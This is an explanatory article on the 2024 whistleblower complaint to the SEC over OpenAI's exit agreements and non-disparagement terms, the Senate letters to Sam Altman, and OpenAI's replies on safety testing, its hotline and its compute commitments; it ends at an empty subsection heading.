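# The 2024 whistleblower complaint and Senate letters about OpenAI's employee agreements

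## OpenAI's exit agreements and the law on silencing whistleblowers, to June 2024

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the sale of stocks and other investments. They alleged that OpenAI's employee agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. The complaint remains unpublished, but Senator Chuck Grassley's office released a follow-up letter that the whistleblowers' lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. On 22 July five other senators, led by Brian Schatz, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, twelve questions about safety and employment, including one about a promise to devote 20 percent of the company's computing capacity to safety research, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer,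 replied.

The dispute arose from the papers that OpenAI gave to departing employees, which combined two kinds of contract term. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which technology companies use routinely, forbids a person to reveal a company's confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company, even with information that is already public. OpenAI's papers were unusual mainly because employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, meaning a share in the company's value that they had already earned.

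### How the exit papers worked

Many OpenAI employees received more of their pay in equity than in salary. The equity consisted of units in a holding company, and OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets out the terms. On the standard schedule, a quarter of an employee's units vested after one year and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. Under Section 7.5(c), anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, or the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones.

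In a general release, an employee usually promises not to sue over anything that happened on the job. But OpenAI's agreement required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which left the drafting to OpenAI. When staff accepted their equity, they in effect agreed to sign a document they had not yet seen.

They saw it when they resigned. The news site Vox obtained and published three versions of the exit papers. In one of them, a letter and General Release, OpenAI (2024) confirmed the resignation and repeated the 60-day condition. The General Release became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. It offered no severance pay, and the employee received only permission to keep the vested equity in return for signing.

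In exchange, the employee gave up much more than the right to sue. Paragraph 14 barred the employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The paragraph has no end date. Because it lists disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, which are false by definition, an accurate criticism could also breach it. Paragraph 10 made the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever" from everyone except the employee's lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee kept quiet because they were content or because they had signed. Under paragraph 11, OpenAI could take back the equity of anyone who broke these terms and recover its legal fees from them, so employees could still lose their equity after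 signing.

OpenAI could also put pressure on former employees without cancelling their equity. The equity had no public market, so employees could turn it into cash mainly through tender offers, which are organised sales of a private company's equity. Section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement let the manager, an OpenAI entity, decide the timing, the price and who could take part. Someone permanently excluded would still own the equity, but it would be worth little. Vox reported that after one former employee declined the first set of papers and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening cancellation and sent new documents, which warned that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

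Vox also reported that OpenAI could reduce to zero the vested equity of any employee it dismissed. The Aestas agreement is somewhat narrower, allowing this only on listed grounds. But one of those grounds gives the company wide discretion, since it requires only a good-faith judgement by the company that a former employee's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

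Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose job was to forecast AI progress, and resigned in April 2024. He wrote to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence, according to a New York Times report by Kevin Roose, reprinted in the NZ Herald. He then refused to sign the exit papers.

Kokotajlo told Roose that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives approximately $2 million, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives nearly $2 million. Estimates naturally vary for an asset without a market price. In a discussion started by simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo called the value unclear but estimated that the equity made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.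 He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company in future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

Kokotajlo's refusal gave him only limited freedom to speak, because the confidentiality terms he had signed when he joined OpenAI still bound him after he left. He could say that the company was reckless, but he could not necessarily reveal the internal facts that had persuaded him.

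He did not have to pay in the end. The 60-day period for someone who left in April would have ended between 31 May and 29 June, and by then the papers were public and OpenAI had backed down.

### Exposure and reversal in May 2024

On 17 May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper published the first account of OpenAI's exit papers, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Piper (2024) described a lifelong ban on criticism and wrote that even acknowledging the NDA's existence violated it. That same week, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling AI much smarter than people, and outsiders were wondering why so few former employees would talk. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood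 this to be a change of policy.

Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged a provision about "potential equity cancellation", repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Kwon told staff in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. The non-disparagement terms may be older. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, reports that OpenAI had asked departing staff to accept them since at least 2017.

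On 22 May Vox published the documents, including the signatures. Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, and Kwon, then general counsel, had signed the exit letter that made vested equity conditional on a release. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the General Release. All three signatures on the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023, were Altman's.

Altman's signature is weaker evidence that he knew about the cancellation clause than Gizmodo took it to be, because the clause is on page 51 of a long company agreement, and chief executives sign such agreements without reading every page. Kwon's position is harder to explain this way, because the letter he signed was short and stated the condition in one plain sentence. Some staff certainly understood the provision, since they were using it. That spring, an OpenAI representative had emailed a departing employee who wanted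 more time, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and added that the company was doing things "by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologized but did not answer directly.

OpenAI went further than its first apologies, announcing that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. In a message to former staff on 23 May, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement",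 which covered Kokotajlo.

OpenAI kept its discretion over tender offers. A spokesperson would say only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as others and that the company did not expect this to change. The announcement also did not change the confidentiality terms that employees had signed on joining.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter about those confidentiality terms, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous, four of whom still worked there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

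The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. to make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by touching vested economic benefits;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
3. to let staff raise concerns with the public as well, so long as they protect trade secrets;
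4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the most demanding, but the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. They argued that until then, employees should remain free to go to the public.

The signatories based their requests on what they saw as a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who believed that a company was training a dangerous model with too few precautions might therefore have nothing unlawful to report. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who represented the group for free, made the same point to Roose and called employees "an important line of safety defence".

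OpenAI answered that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that staff already had an anonymous integrity hotline. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a newsletter article by the technology journalist Casey Newton, criticized the group for offering few specifics. Newton found only one concrete charge in Kokotajlo's interview, that Microsoft had tested a new model in its Bing search engine without the approval of a joint safety board, and Microsoft denied it. Newton granted that the confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin. The objection is a fair comment on the evidence about OpenAI's safety record, but it does little to weaken the case for the requests, which concern what employees may say in future.

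### Rule 21F-17(a) and whistleblower awards

The complaint to the SEC was based on the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The Act created a whistleblower programme at the SEC that pays people for useful information and prohibits employers from retaliating against those who provide it. The SEC (2011) then adopted detailed rules, numbered 21F-1 to 21F-17, which took effect on 12 August 2011.

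The SEC pays a whistleblower award only if the person gives it original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is between 10 and 30 percent of the money that the authorities collect. Even at 30 percent, an employee in Kokotajlo's position would have needed a penalty of roughly $6 million to replace the lost equity, with no certainty of an award. Whistleblowers may stay anonymous if they file through a lawyer.

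Rule 21F-17(a) protects the flow of information on which the programme relies. The rule appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulation, under the title *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It begins, "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. The prohibited actions include "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" to stop such communication, with an exception for certain information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality. Because the rule covers "possible" violations, nobody has to prove an underlying fraud, and a contract can break the rule by discouraging reports even if the company has committed none. The whistleblowers could therefore avoid part of the gap that the Right to Warn signatories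 had described, because they had to show only that OpenAI's agreements were illegal, not its handling of AI risk.

The SEC's rule applies to any "person", which in securities law includes companies, and it makes no exception for private companies such as OpenAI. Private companies also sell securities to investors and give them to staff, and the laws against securities fraud cover those transactions. The cover notice of the Aestas agreement states that OpenAI's employee interests had not been registered under the Securities Act. A company that issues unregistered interests avoids many disclosure duties, but it still may not mislead the people who buy or hold them. An OpenAI employee could therefore have had something to report to the SEC, for instance that the company had deceived its investors.

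The lawyer Keith Paul Bishop observed that the rule seemingly could apply to anyone, and in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* he called it "outrageously broad". The SEC has enforced the rule against separation agreements since 2015, but the cases that *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* examines ended in settlements, so no court ruled on such an objection in those cases.

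Whether OpenAI's agreements complied with the rule depends on their exact wording. The published General Release did not flatly forbid reports to the SEC, since paragraph 5 stated that nothing in the release stopped an employee from giving information to any state or federal agency. But that exception covered only the release, and paragraph 12 left the confidentiality agreement from the start of employment in full force. In paragraph 5 the employee also waived any recovery if an agency pursued claims on the employee's behalf, and in paragraph 20 any further recovery "from OpenAI" for taking part in an agency's investigation. OpenAI could argue that neither waiver covered a whistleblower award, because the SEC pays the award, not the company. However, an employee with seven days to decide, and perhaps no lawyer, could easily have thought that the waivers did cover awards. The loss of awards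 became one of the four violations that the whistleblowers alleged.

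## The complaint to the SEC and Grassley's letter, June to August 2024

The whistleblowers' lawyers filed the SEC complaint in June 2024, with OpenAI agreements attached as exhibits. On 1 July they sent Gensler a seven-page follow-up letter urging the SEC to open an investigation immediately. The whistleblowers also gave the letter to Grassley's office, which passed a copy to the press, and The Washington Post (2024) first reported the story on 13 July.

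The whistleblowers' lawyers, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, issued a press release the same day, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). Despite the title, only the letter had become public. The firm kept the complaint and its clients' names confidential to protect the integrity of the investigation. The complaint may well go further than the letter. *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* describes it as a request to investigate both the NDAs and any wrongdoing they may have scared employees out of reporting. The whistleblowers may have reported specific wrongdoing at OpenAI, but no such allegation from the complaint has become public.

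The public also does not know who the whistleblowers are or how many there are. Kohn said he acted for one or more current or former employees, and Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes the phrase "one or more" from the letter. The Post interviewed "one of the whistleblowers", which suggests there are at least two.

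The exhibits are also unpublished, and they probably include more than the exit papers that Vox had obtained. Legal Dive quotes the lawyers' claim that staff had to sign illegal contracts "to obtain employment, severance payments, and other financial consideration". The General Release that Vox published offered no severance pay, so the lawyers seem to have seen other agreements.

### The four alleged violations

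In the July 1 letter, the lawyers listed four kinds of terms they said were illegal and, for each, cited earlier SEC orders against other companies. The companies discussed below all settled without admitting or denying the findings. Their cases show how the SEC reads Rule 21F-17(a), but not whether a court would agree.

The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Telling the SEC that a company has misled its investors is a derogatory statement to a third party, so an employee who read such a clause literally would conclude that a report could cost them their vested equity. The lawyers cited Brink's, the security company, which from 2015 to 2019 barred employees from disclosing financial or business information to any third party without its written approval, with no exemption for SEC whistleblowers. The SEC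 (2022) imposed a penalty of $400,000. The SEC's summary mentions a ban on disclosing information but not on criticism, so the case seems to support the allegation mainly by analogy.

This allegation is also hard to reconcile with the General Release, because the exception in paragraph 5 for reports to agencies also applied to the ban on disparagement. The lawyers may have been relying on a different version, or they may have thought the exception too vague to reassure anyone, but only the exhibits could resolve this.

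The allegation about prior consent is more serious, if true. According to the lawyers, OpenAI required staff to get its permission before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. An employee who asks reveals to the company that they are thinking of reporting it, which defeats the anonymity the SEC offers. The company can then also refuse permission.

The main precedent is the SEC's first case about restrictive wording, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC (2015) announced a $130,000 penalty for the wording alone, as it had found no apparent instance of KBR preventing anyone from talking to the agency.

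Brink's went further than KBR by adding a clause, shortly after the KBR case, that made employees liable for $75,000 in damages if they broke the agreement. In its order, quoted in an NYU database of enforcement cases, the SEC found that Brink's had forced employees to choose between "identifying themselves to the company as whistleblowers" and potentially paying that sum plus legal fees. Brink's seems to have understood the problem, because in 2017 it added whistleblower protections to its executives' severance agreements while leaving the old wording in place for ordinary staff.

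If OpenAI did require consent, the requirement was most likely in the confidentiality agreement that staff signed on joining, which the General Release left in force. Kohn told the Post that OpenAI had instructed employees to keep company information confidential and threatened them with "severe sanctions", including prosecution under trade secret law, without acknowledging their right to report to the government. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) summarises his firm's fact sheet, which cites the Defend Trade Secrets Act. That law gives people immunity when they disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation, which employees would not have learned from the contract alone.

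OpenAI also made staff keep the terms of the agreements confidential. The lawyers objected that the agreements contained securities violations, so this requirement concealed the evidence. Employees who believe they may not show a contract to the SEC cannot easily report that it is illegal.

The lawyers cited the SEC's case against J.P. Morgan Securities, which between March 2020 and July 2023 regularly asked clients to sign a confidential release when it paid them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) explains that clients could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact it on their own initiative. The confidentiality clause, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler quotes, covered even "the existence or terms of this Agreement". The bank had separately reported some of the disputes to FINRA,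 the brokerage industry's own regulator, but the SEC held that this did not mitigate the wording. OpenAI's General Release was more permissive, because the exception in paragraph 5 did not limit employees to answering questions. The comparison is stronger for any OpenAI agreement that lacked such an exception.

The allegation that OpenAI made employees waive whistleblower awards has the best support in the published papers. Congress created the awards partly to compensate people for the damage that reporting an employer may do to their careers, and employees who waive them still take that risk. The lawyers cited several cases, including one against BlueLinx, a distributor of building products. According to the SEC's *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016), BlueLinx paid a $265,000 penalty for making departing employees give up any money from a complaint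 to the SEC or another agency, or risk losing their severance pay.

OpenAI's exit papers worked similarly, with vested equity instead of severance pay. But the waivers in the General Release were narrower and arguably did not cover whistleblower awards. Whether the SEC would treat them like BlueLinx's waiver depends on how much weight it gives to how an ordinary employee would have understood them.

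### The remedies

Besides an investigation, the lawyers wanted the SEC to:

1. make OpenAI hand over every contract containing an NDA, including employment, severance and investor agreements;
2. make OpenAI tell all past and current employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously;
3. fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, to the extent that the SEC thought appropriate;
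4. direct OpenAI to correct the "culture of secrecy" that its past actions had created.

Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) also reports the request for investor agreements, which extended the matter beyond employees. The J.P. Morgan case was also a useful precedent for this request because the bank had silenced its customers.

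Fines for each agreement could add up to a large or small total, depending on the sum per contract. Thousands of new Brink's employees signed the restrictive agreement every year, yet the company paid only $400,000 in total. Penalties had risen by 2024. Legal Dive notes that the investment firm D.E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023 for a confidentiality term without an exception for SEC whistleblowers. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan’s ‘Eye-Opening’ Penalty Signals SEC Whistleblower Focus* (2024) called the bank's $18 million penalty the largest of its kind.

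The size of the fine also affects what the whistleblowers could receive. The penalties against KBR, BlueLinx and Brink's fell short of the $1 million threshold for an award. A penalty like J.P. Morgan's would bring an award of between $1.8 million and $5.4 million.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told The Washington Post in July that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. On 1 August another spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the paper that the policy covered reports to "any national, federal, state, or local government agency", and that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees in May and had since updated its documents. Altman wrote on X that day that staff should feel comfortable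 raising concerns, and that OpenAI had also given up its right to cancel vested equity.

This is a reasonable defence. OpenAI had dropped its most coercive terms before the whistleblowers complained, the published General Release expressly allowed reports to agencies, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI stopped anyone from contacting a regulator.

The KBR case is the main obstacle to a defence based on OpenAI's early reversal. The SEC penalised KBR even though it had voluntarily amended its wording and had apparently not blocked any report. The lawyers stressed this in the July 1 letter, and added that KBR had drafted its NDA before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. OpenAI's reversal might persuade the SEC to impose a smaller penalty or none, but on this precedent it would not erase a past violation.

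OpenAI's reforms also addressed only part of the complaint. Removing a non-disparagement clause does not remove a consent requirement or restore an employee's right to an award. The whistleblower policy may deal with consent, but employees who had signed a stricter contract could reasonably wonder which document applied. None of the three statements mentioned awards. Bourgeois's claim about "all" employees left out the exception OpenAI had made in May for mutual clauses. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether the agreements the lawyers called "prior NDAs" were still in effect.

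People who signed earlier agreements may still believe that the old terms bind them. The BlueLinx and Brink's settlements required the companies to make reasonable efforts to tell former employees that they could give information to the SEC and accept awards. OpenAI wrote to former staff in May, but its known assurances concerned vested equity and non-disparagement. Legal Dive also considered it appropriate to notify earlier signatories, even if OpenAI's latest agreements complied with the law.

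### Safety warnings and the limits of securities law

Even if the complaint fully succeeded, it would protect only some of the warnings that an AI company's employees might want to give. Rule 21F-17(a) covers communication with the SEC about possible securities law violations. An employee who believes that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon may have evidence of fraud if the company falsely assured investors that it had tested the model thoroughly. But if the company made no such claim, or disclosed the risk, the SEC may have nothing to investigate, however dangerous the model is.

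The lawyers tried to fill this gap by citing President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which they argued required every federal agency to help mitigate the risks of AI. The argument was weak even before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An executive order cannot give an agency powers that Congress has not given it, and the lawyers themselves described this one as directing agencies to enforce existing laws against fraud.

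SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2022) had already argued for a narrow reading of the rule in *A Caution on the Limits of Authority*. She agreed that Brink's had violated it but objected to a settlement term requiring the company to tell employees that they could report to any government agency. In her view, the SEC's authority extends only to the flow of information to the SEC. OpenAI's whistleblowers wanted the SEC to make clear that staff could also go to other federal and state authorities, but the SEC could not impose that if Peirce is right. The SEC still accepted the Brink's settlement, so a company that wants to settle may agree to broader terms.

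Kohn has argued that the law protects more safety warnings than people think. Whistleblower Network News reports him saying that about 45 states, including California, recognise public policy exceptions that could cover an AI developer with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact", even if nobody has broken a law. These exceptions limit an employer's freedom to dismiss people at will, so they generally help employees who lose their jobs. They would do less for someone who has already resigned and is worried about vested equity. In 2026, Sayidali and colleagues still considered that the law had offered Kokotajlo and the other Right to Warn signatories little protection.

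Kohn advised filing an anonymous complaint with the SEC or with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives and runs a similar programme. That is sensible for an employee who can connect a safety problem to something the company told its investors.

### Grassley's letter of 1 August 2024

Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had campaigned against restrictive NDAs for over a decade. His staff spoke with OpenAI's on 19 July and again on 29 July and requested records, including past and current employment agreements. OpenAI had not provided them when he wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) cited the whistleblowers' letter and the Post's report that OpenAI had rushed the testing of its GPT-4o model, and made three requests, with a deadline of 15 August:

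1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements? If so, it should provide the new versions.
2. How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities? OpenAI should provide the records, including which authorities were involved, what the information was and whether it had allowed the disclosure.
3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and what were the basis and outcome of each?

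Grassley's most useful request was for the new agreements, which would have let him check OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the problem. The number of employee requests for permission to report concerns would have been harder to interpret. A high number would show that staff believed they needed permission, but zero could mean that no rule required it, that nobody had anything to report, or that the rule had scared employees out of asking. OpenAI's answer about investigations would have shown whether the SEC was investigating the company, which the SEC itself would not disclose.

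Grassley was then the senior minority member of the Senate Budget Committee and could not compel an answer on his own. OpenAI had replied to the Schatz letter the day before Grassley sent his. No reply to Grassley has become public, though OpenAI may have answered him privately. When his office announced his AI whistleblower bill in 2025, a background note mentioned the letter to Altman but no response. That year Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reported only that OpenAI "claims to have since rectified such agreements".

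### The SEC's response to December 2026

Kohn told the Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint but did not say how. The Post could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation, and the agency told other news organisations that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists.

No SEC enforcement action against OpenAI over these agreements had become public by December 2026. That doesn't show whether the SEC rejected the complaint or closed the case, because it normally investigates in private and need not announce that it has stopped. Under the general five-year limit for federal civil penalties, the SEC would have until spring 2029 to seek them over agreements signed in spring 2024.

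OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public could lead it to disclose some information. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the company had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration statement filed with the SEC before such a sale. The public cannot read a confidential draft. A public S-1 must describe material legal proceedings, including any that the company knows the government is planning, but an inquiry into employee agreements might not count as material. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, and a penalty as large as J.P. Morgan's would be about 0.002 percent of that.

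## The senators' twelve questions and OpenAI's reply, July and August 2024

On 22 July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman with questions that went well beyond contracts. The signatories were Schatz of Hawaii, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, all Democrats, and Angus King of Maine, an independent. They wanted to know whether OpenAI was keeping its public promises on safety, partly because it was developing cybersecurity tools with national security and defence agencies. They requested answers by 13 August.

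The senators cited five news reports. Three covered the Right to Warn letter, the resignations of Sutskever and Leike, and the SEC complaint. A fourth, in The New York Times, was about a hack of OpenAI. The fifth, which The Washington Post published on 12 July, described how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, the model it released on 13 May.

### The testing of GPT-4o

The Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the model's safety tests into one week to meet the launch date. Three people told the paper that the safety team had felt pressure to rush through new tests for catastrophic risks, according to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site. One said, "We basically failed at the process." Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group, which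 reviews test results before a release, had limited time to analyse them.

In July 2023 OpenAI had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. White House spokeswoman Robyn Patterson told the Post that companies had promised independent safety testing and public transparency, and that President Biden expected them to keep those promises.

OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue safety work. Futurism reports that one member of the preparedness team, which tests models for severe risks, said there had been enough time to complete the tests, but the Examiner quotes a representative of the team who called the schedule "just not the best way to do it".

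These accounts are compatible, since OpenAI could have completed every test and still left its reviewers too little time to act on a bad result. The party invitations suggest managers did not expect the tests to change the release date, but the delayed features suggest safety work did affect what OpenAI released. The critics were anonymous, and they complained about the process more than any particular danger in the finished model.

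### Kwon's reply

Within days of the senators' letter, OpenAI posted several statements on X about its safety committee, its testing framework and its revision of employment contracts. The Decoder thought these were possibly a reaction to the senators. Kwon sent the formal reply on 31 July, almost two weeks early, and Altman posted a short version on X the next day.

The table compares Kwon's answers with six of the twelve questions.

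| The senators' question | Kwon's answer | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research? | OpenAI upholds its commitment, which covers safety work across the company | How much compute safety research had received |
| 2. Will it refrain from enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, unless the agreement is mutual | How many people have mutual agreements |
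| 3. Will it remove other penalties, such as exclusion from tender offers? | It has never cancelled vested equity and will not do so | Whether it could still exclude critics from tender offers |
| 4. How can staff raise concerns, and have they raised any about cybersecurity? | They can use an anonymous hotline, among other channels | Whether staff had raised cybersecurity concerns |
| 6. Does OpenAI protect its own whistleblowers, as it requires its suppliers to do? | Its handbook prohibits retaliation | Whether the handbook overrides a stricter contract |
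| 9. Will it give government agencies its next model to test before release? | It is moving towards an agreement on early access | Whether the government could delay a release |

The other questions were about the theft of models, outside testing, the monitoring of released models, later studies of their effects, and the White House commitments. On monitoring, the senators asked how large a pattern of misuse had to become before OpenAI was "highly likely" to notice it.

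Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, objected that Kwon had ignored the important questions and described loosely related safety work instead. He cared most about the questions on tender offers, staff concerns about cybersecurity, and early government access to OpenAI's models. His criticism is fair on the first two but too harsh on government access, because Kwon partly answered that question and OpenAI soon did more.

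### Penalties for criticism and channels for concerns

Kwon's clearest commitment was on non-disparagement agreements. NDTV reported that OpenAI would not enforce them against current or former employees, except in specific cases where the agreement was mutual. The exception has a reasonable basis, since an employee may want to keep OpenAI's promise not to disparage them. But employees with the bargaining power to get that promise are more likely to be senior, and senior employees tend to know more about how the company makes decisions. The exception could therefore cover few people and still keep important criticism from the public.

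The senators also asked OpenAI to remove any other provision that could punish public criticism, such as the power to keep people from selling equity in tender offers. If OpenAI refused, they wanted to know why, and what would prevent it from using such provisions against whistleblowers. Kwon replied only that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and that it had told staff and former staff in May and July that it would not do so whatever they had signed, a promise that did not cover tender offers.

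Stein-Perlman found the omission puzzling. Excluding a critic from a sale would embarrass OpenAI, so even a ruthless company would gain little by keeping that option and would benefit somewhat from giving it up. Perhaps OpenAI's lawyers wanted to preserve the company's general discretion over sales. Former employees who relied on a future tender offer still had reason to be careful about what they said.

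The senators' question about retaliation drew on OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct, which requires suppliers to protect whistleblowers and give them channels for reporting. The senators asked whether OpenAI did the same. Kwon pointed to the employee handbook and to an "Integrity Line" through which staff could anonymously raise concerns about AI safety or violations of law and policy. According to a later letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024), he said OpenAI set up the hotline in March 2024. OpenAI (2026) gives April in a post about its policy on raising concerns. Both dates are before Vox revealed the exit papers.

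The hotline fell short of the independent process the Right to Warn signatories had requested. In its 2026 post, OpenAI says its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of potential violations, and that the board's audit committee may also see "certain issues". That may work well for ordinary misconduct, but it is less suitable for someone whose concern is about the company's leaders.

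Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, thought even the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the effect of the old agreements. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) quotes him asking what OpenAI was doing to become "an organization that welcomes oversight".

### Outside testing and early government access

The senators asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release, and whether it would include such experts in its governance, for instance on its safety and security committee. Kwon cited that committee, which OpenAI had created at the end of May and which was then reviewing the company's processes and policies. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* notes that Altman was among the board members who led the committee, which raised concerns that the company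 was policing itself.

OpenAI has since given outside researchers closer access. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company.

The question about government testing produced the most concrete result. Kwon wrote that OpenAI was "moving towards an agreement" with the US AI Safety Institute to give it early access to OpenAI's next model. The institute is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Altman repeated this on X and said the purpose was to advance the science of AI evaluation.

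On 29 August, NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after their public release, study their risks with the companies, and suggest safety improvements. In one respect, the agreements went further than the senators' request, which covered only the next model.

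But the agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST's announcement mentions neither a minimum testing time nor a power to delay a release. If the institute had found a serious problem, it could have had to rely on OpenAI to act on it. A short testing period, the staff's main complaint about GPT-4o, could also have limited what the institute's testers found.

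### The 20 percent compute promise

The senators first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". OpenAI had promised less than that when it launched Superalignment, offering "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

The words "secured to date" fix the amount at its July 2023 level. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by then and so promised 20. If its total later grew to 1,000 units, those 20 would be 2 percent of the total, while the promise as the senators understood it would require 200.

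The offer was still substantial. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as writing at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount". But many people missed that the share would shrink as OpenAI grew.

Kwon did not correct the senators' mistake. He wrote that OpenAI had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" over a multi-year period. This was accurate, but readers could tell that the amount was fixed only from the word "had". Altman omitted that word, writing of "at least 20% of the computing resources". NDTV then reported that OpenAI would allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research, a larger commitment than OpenAI had made.

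#### What the Superalignment team received

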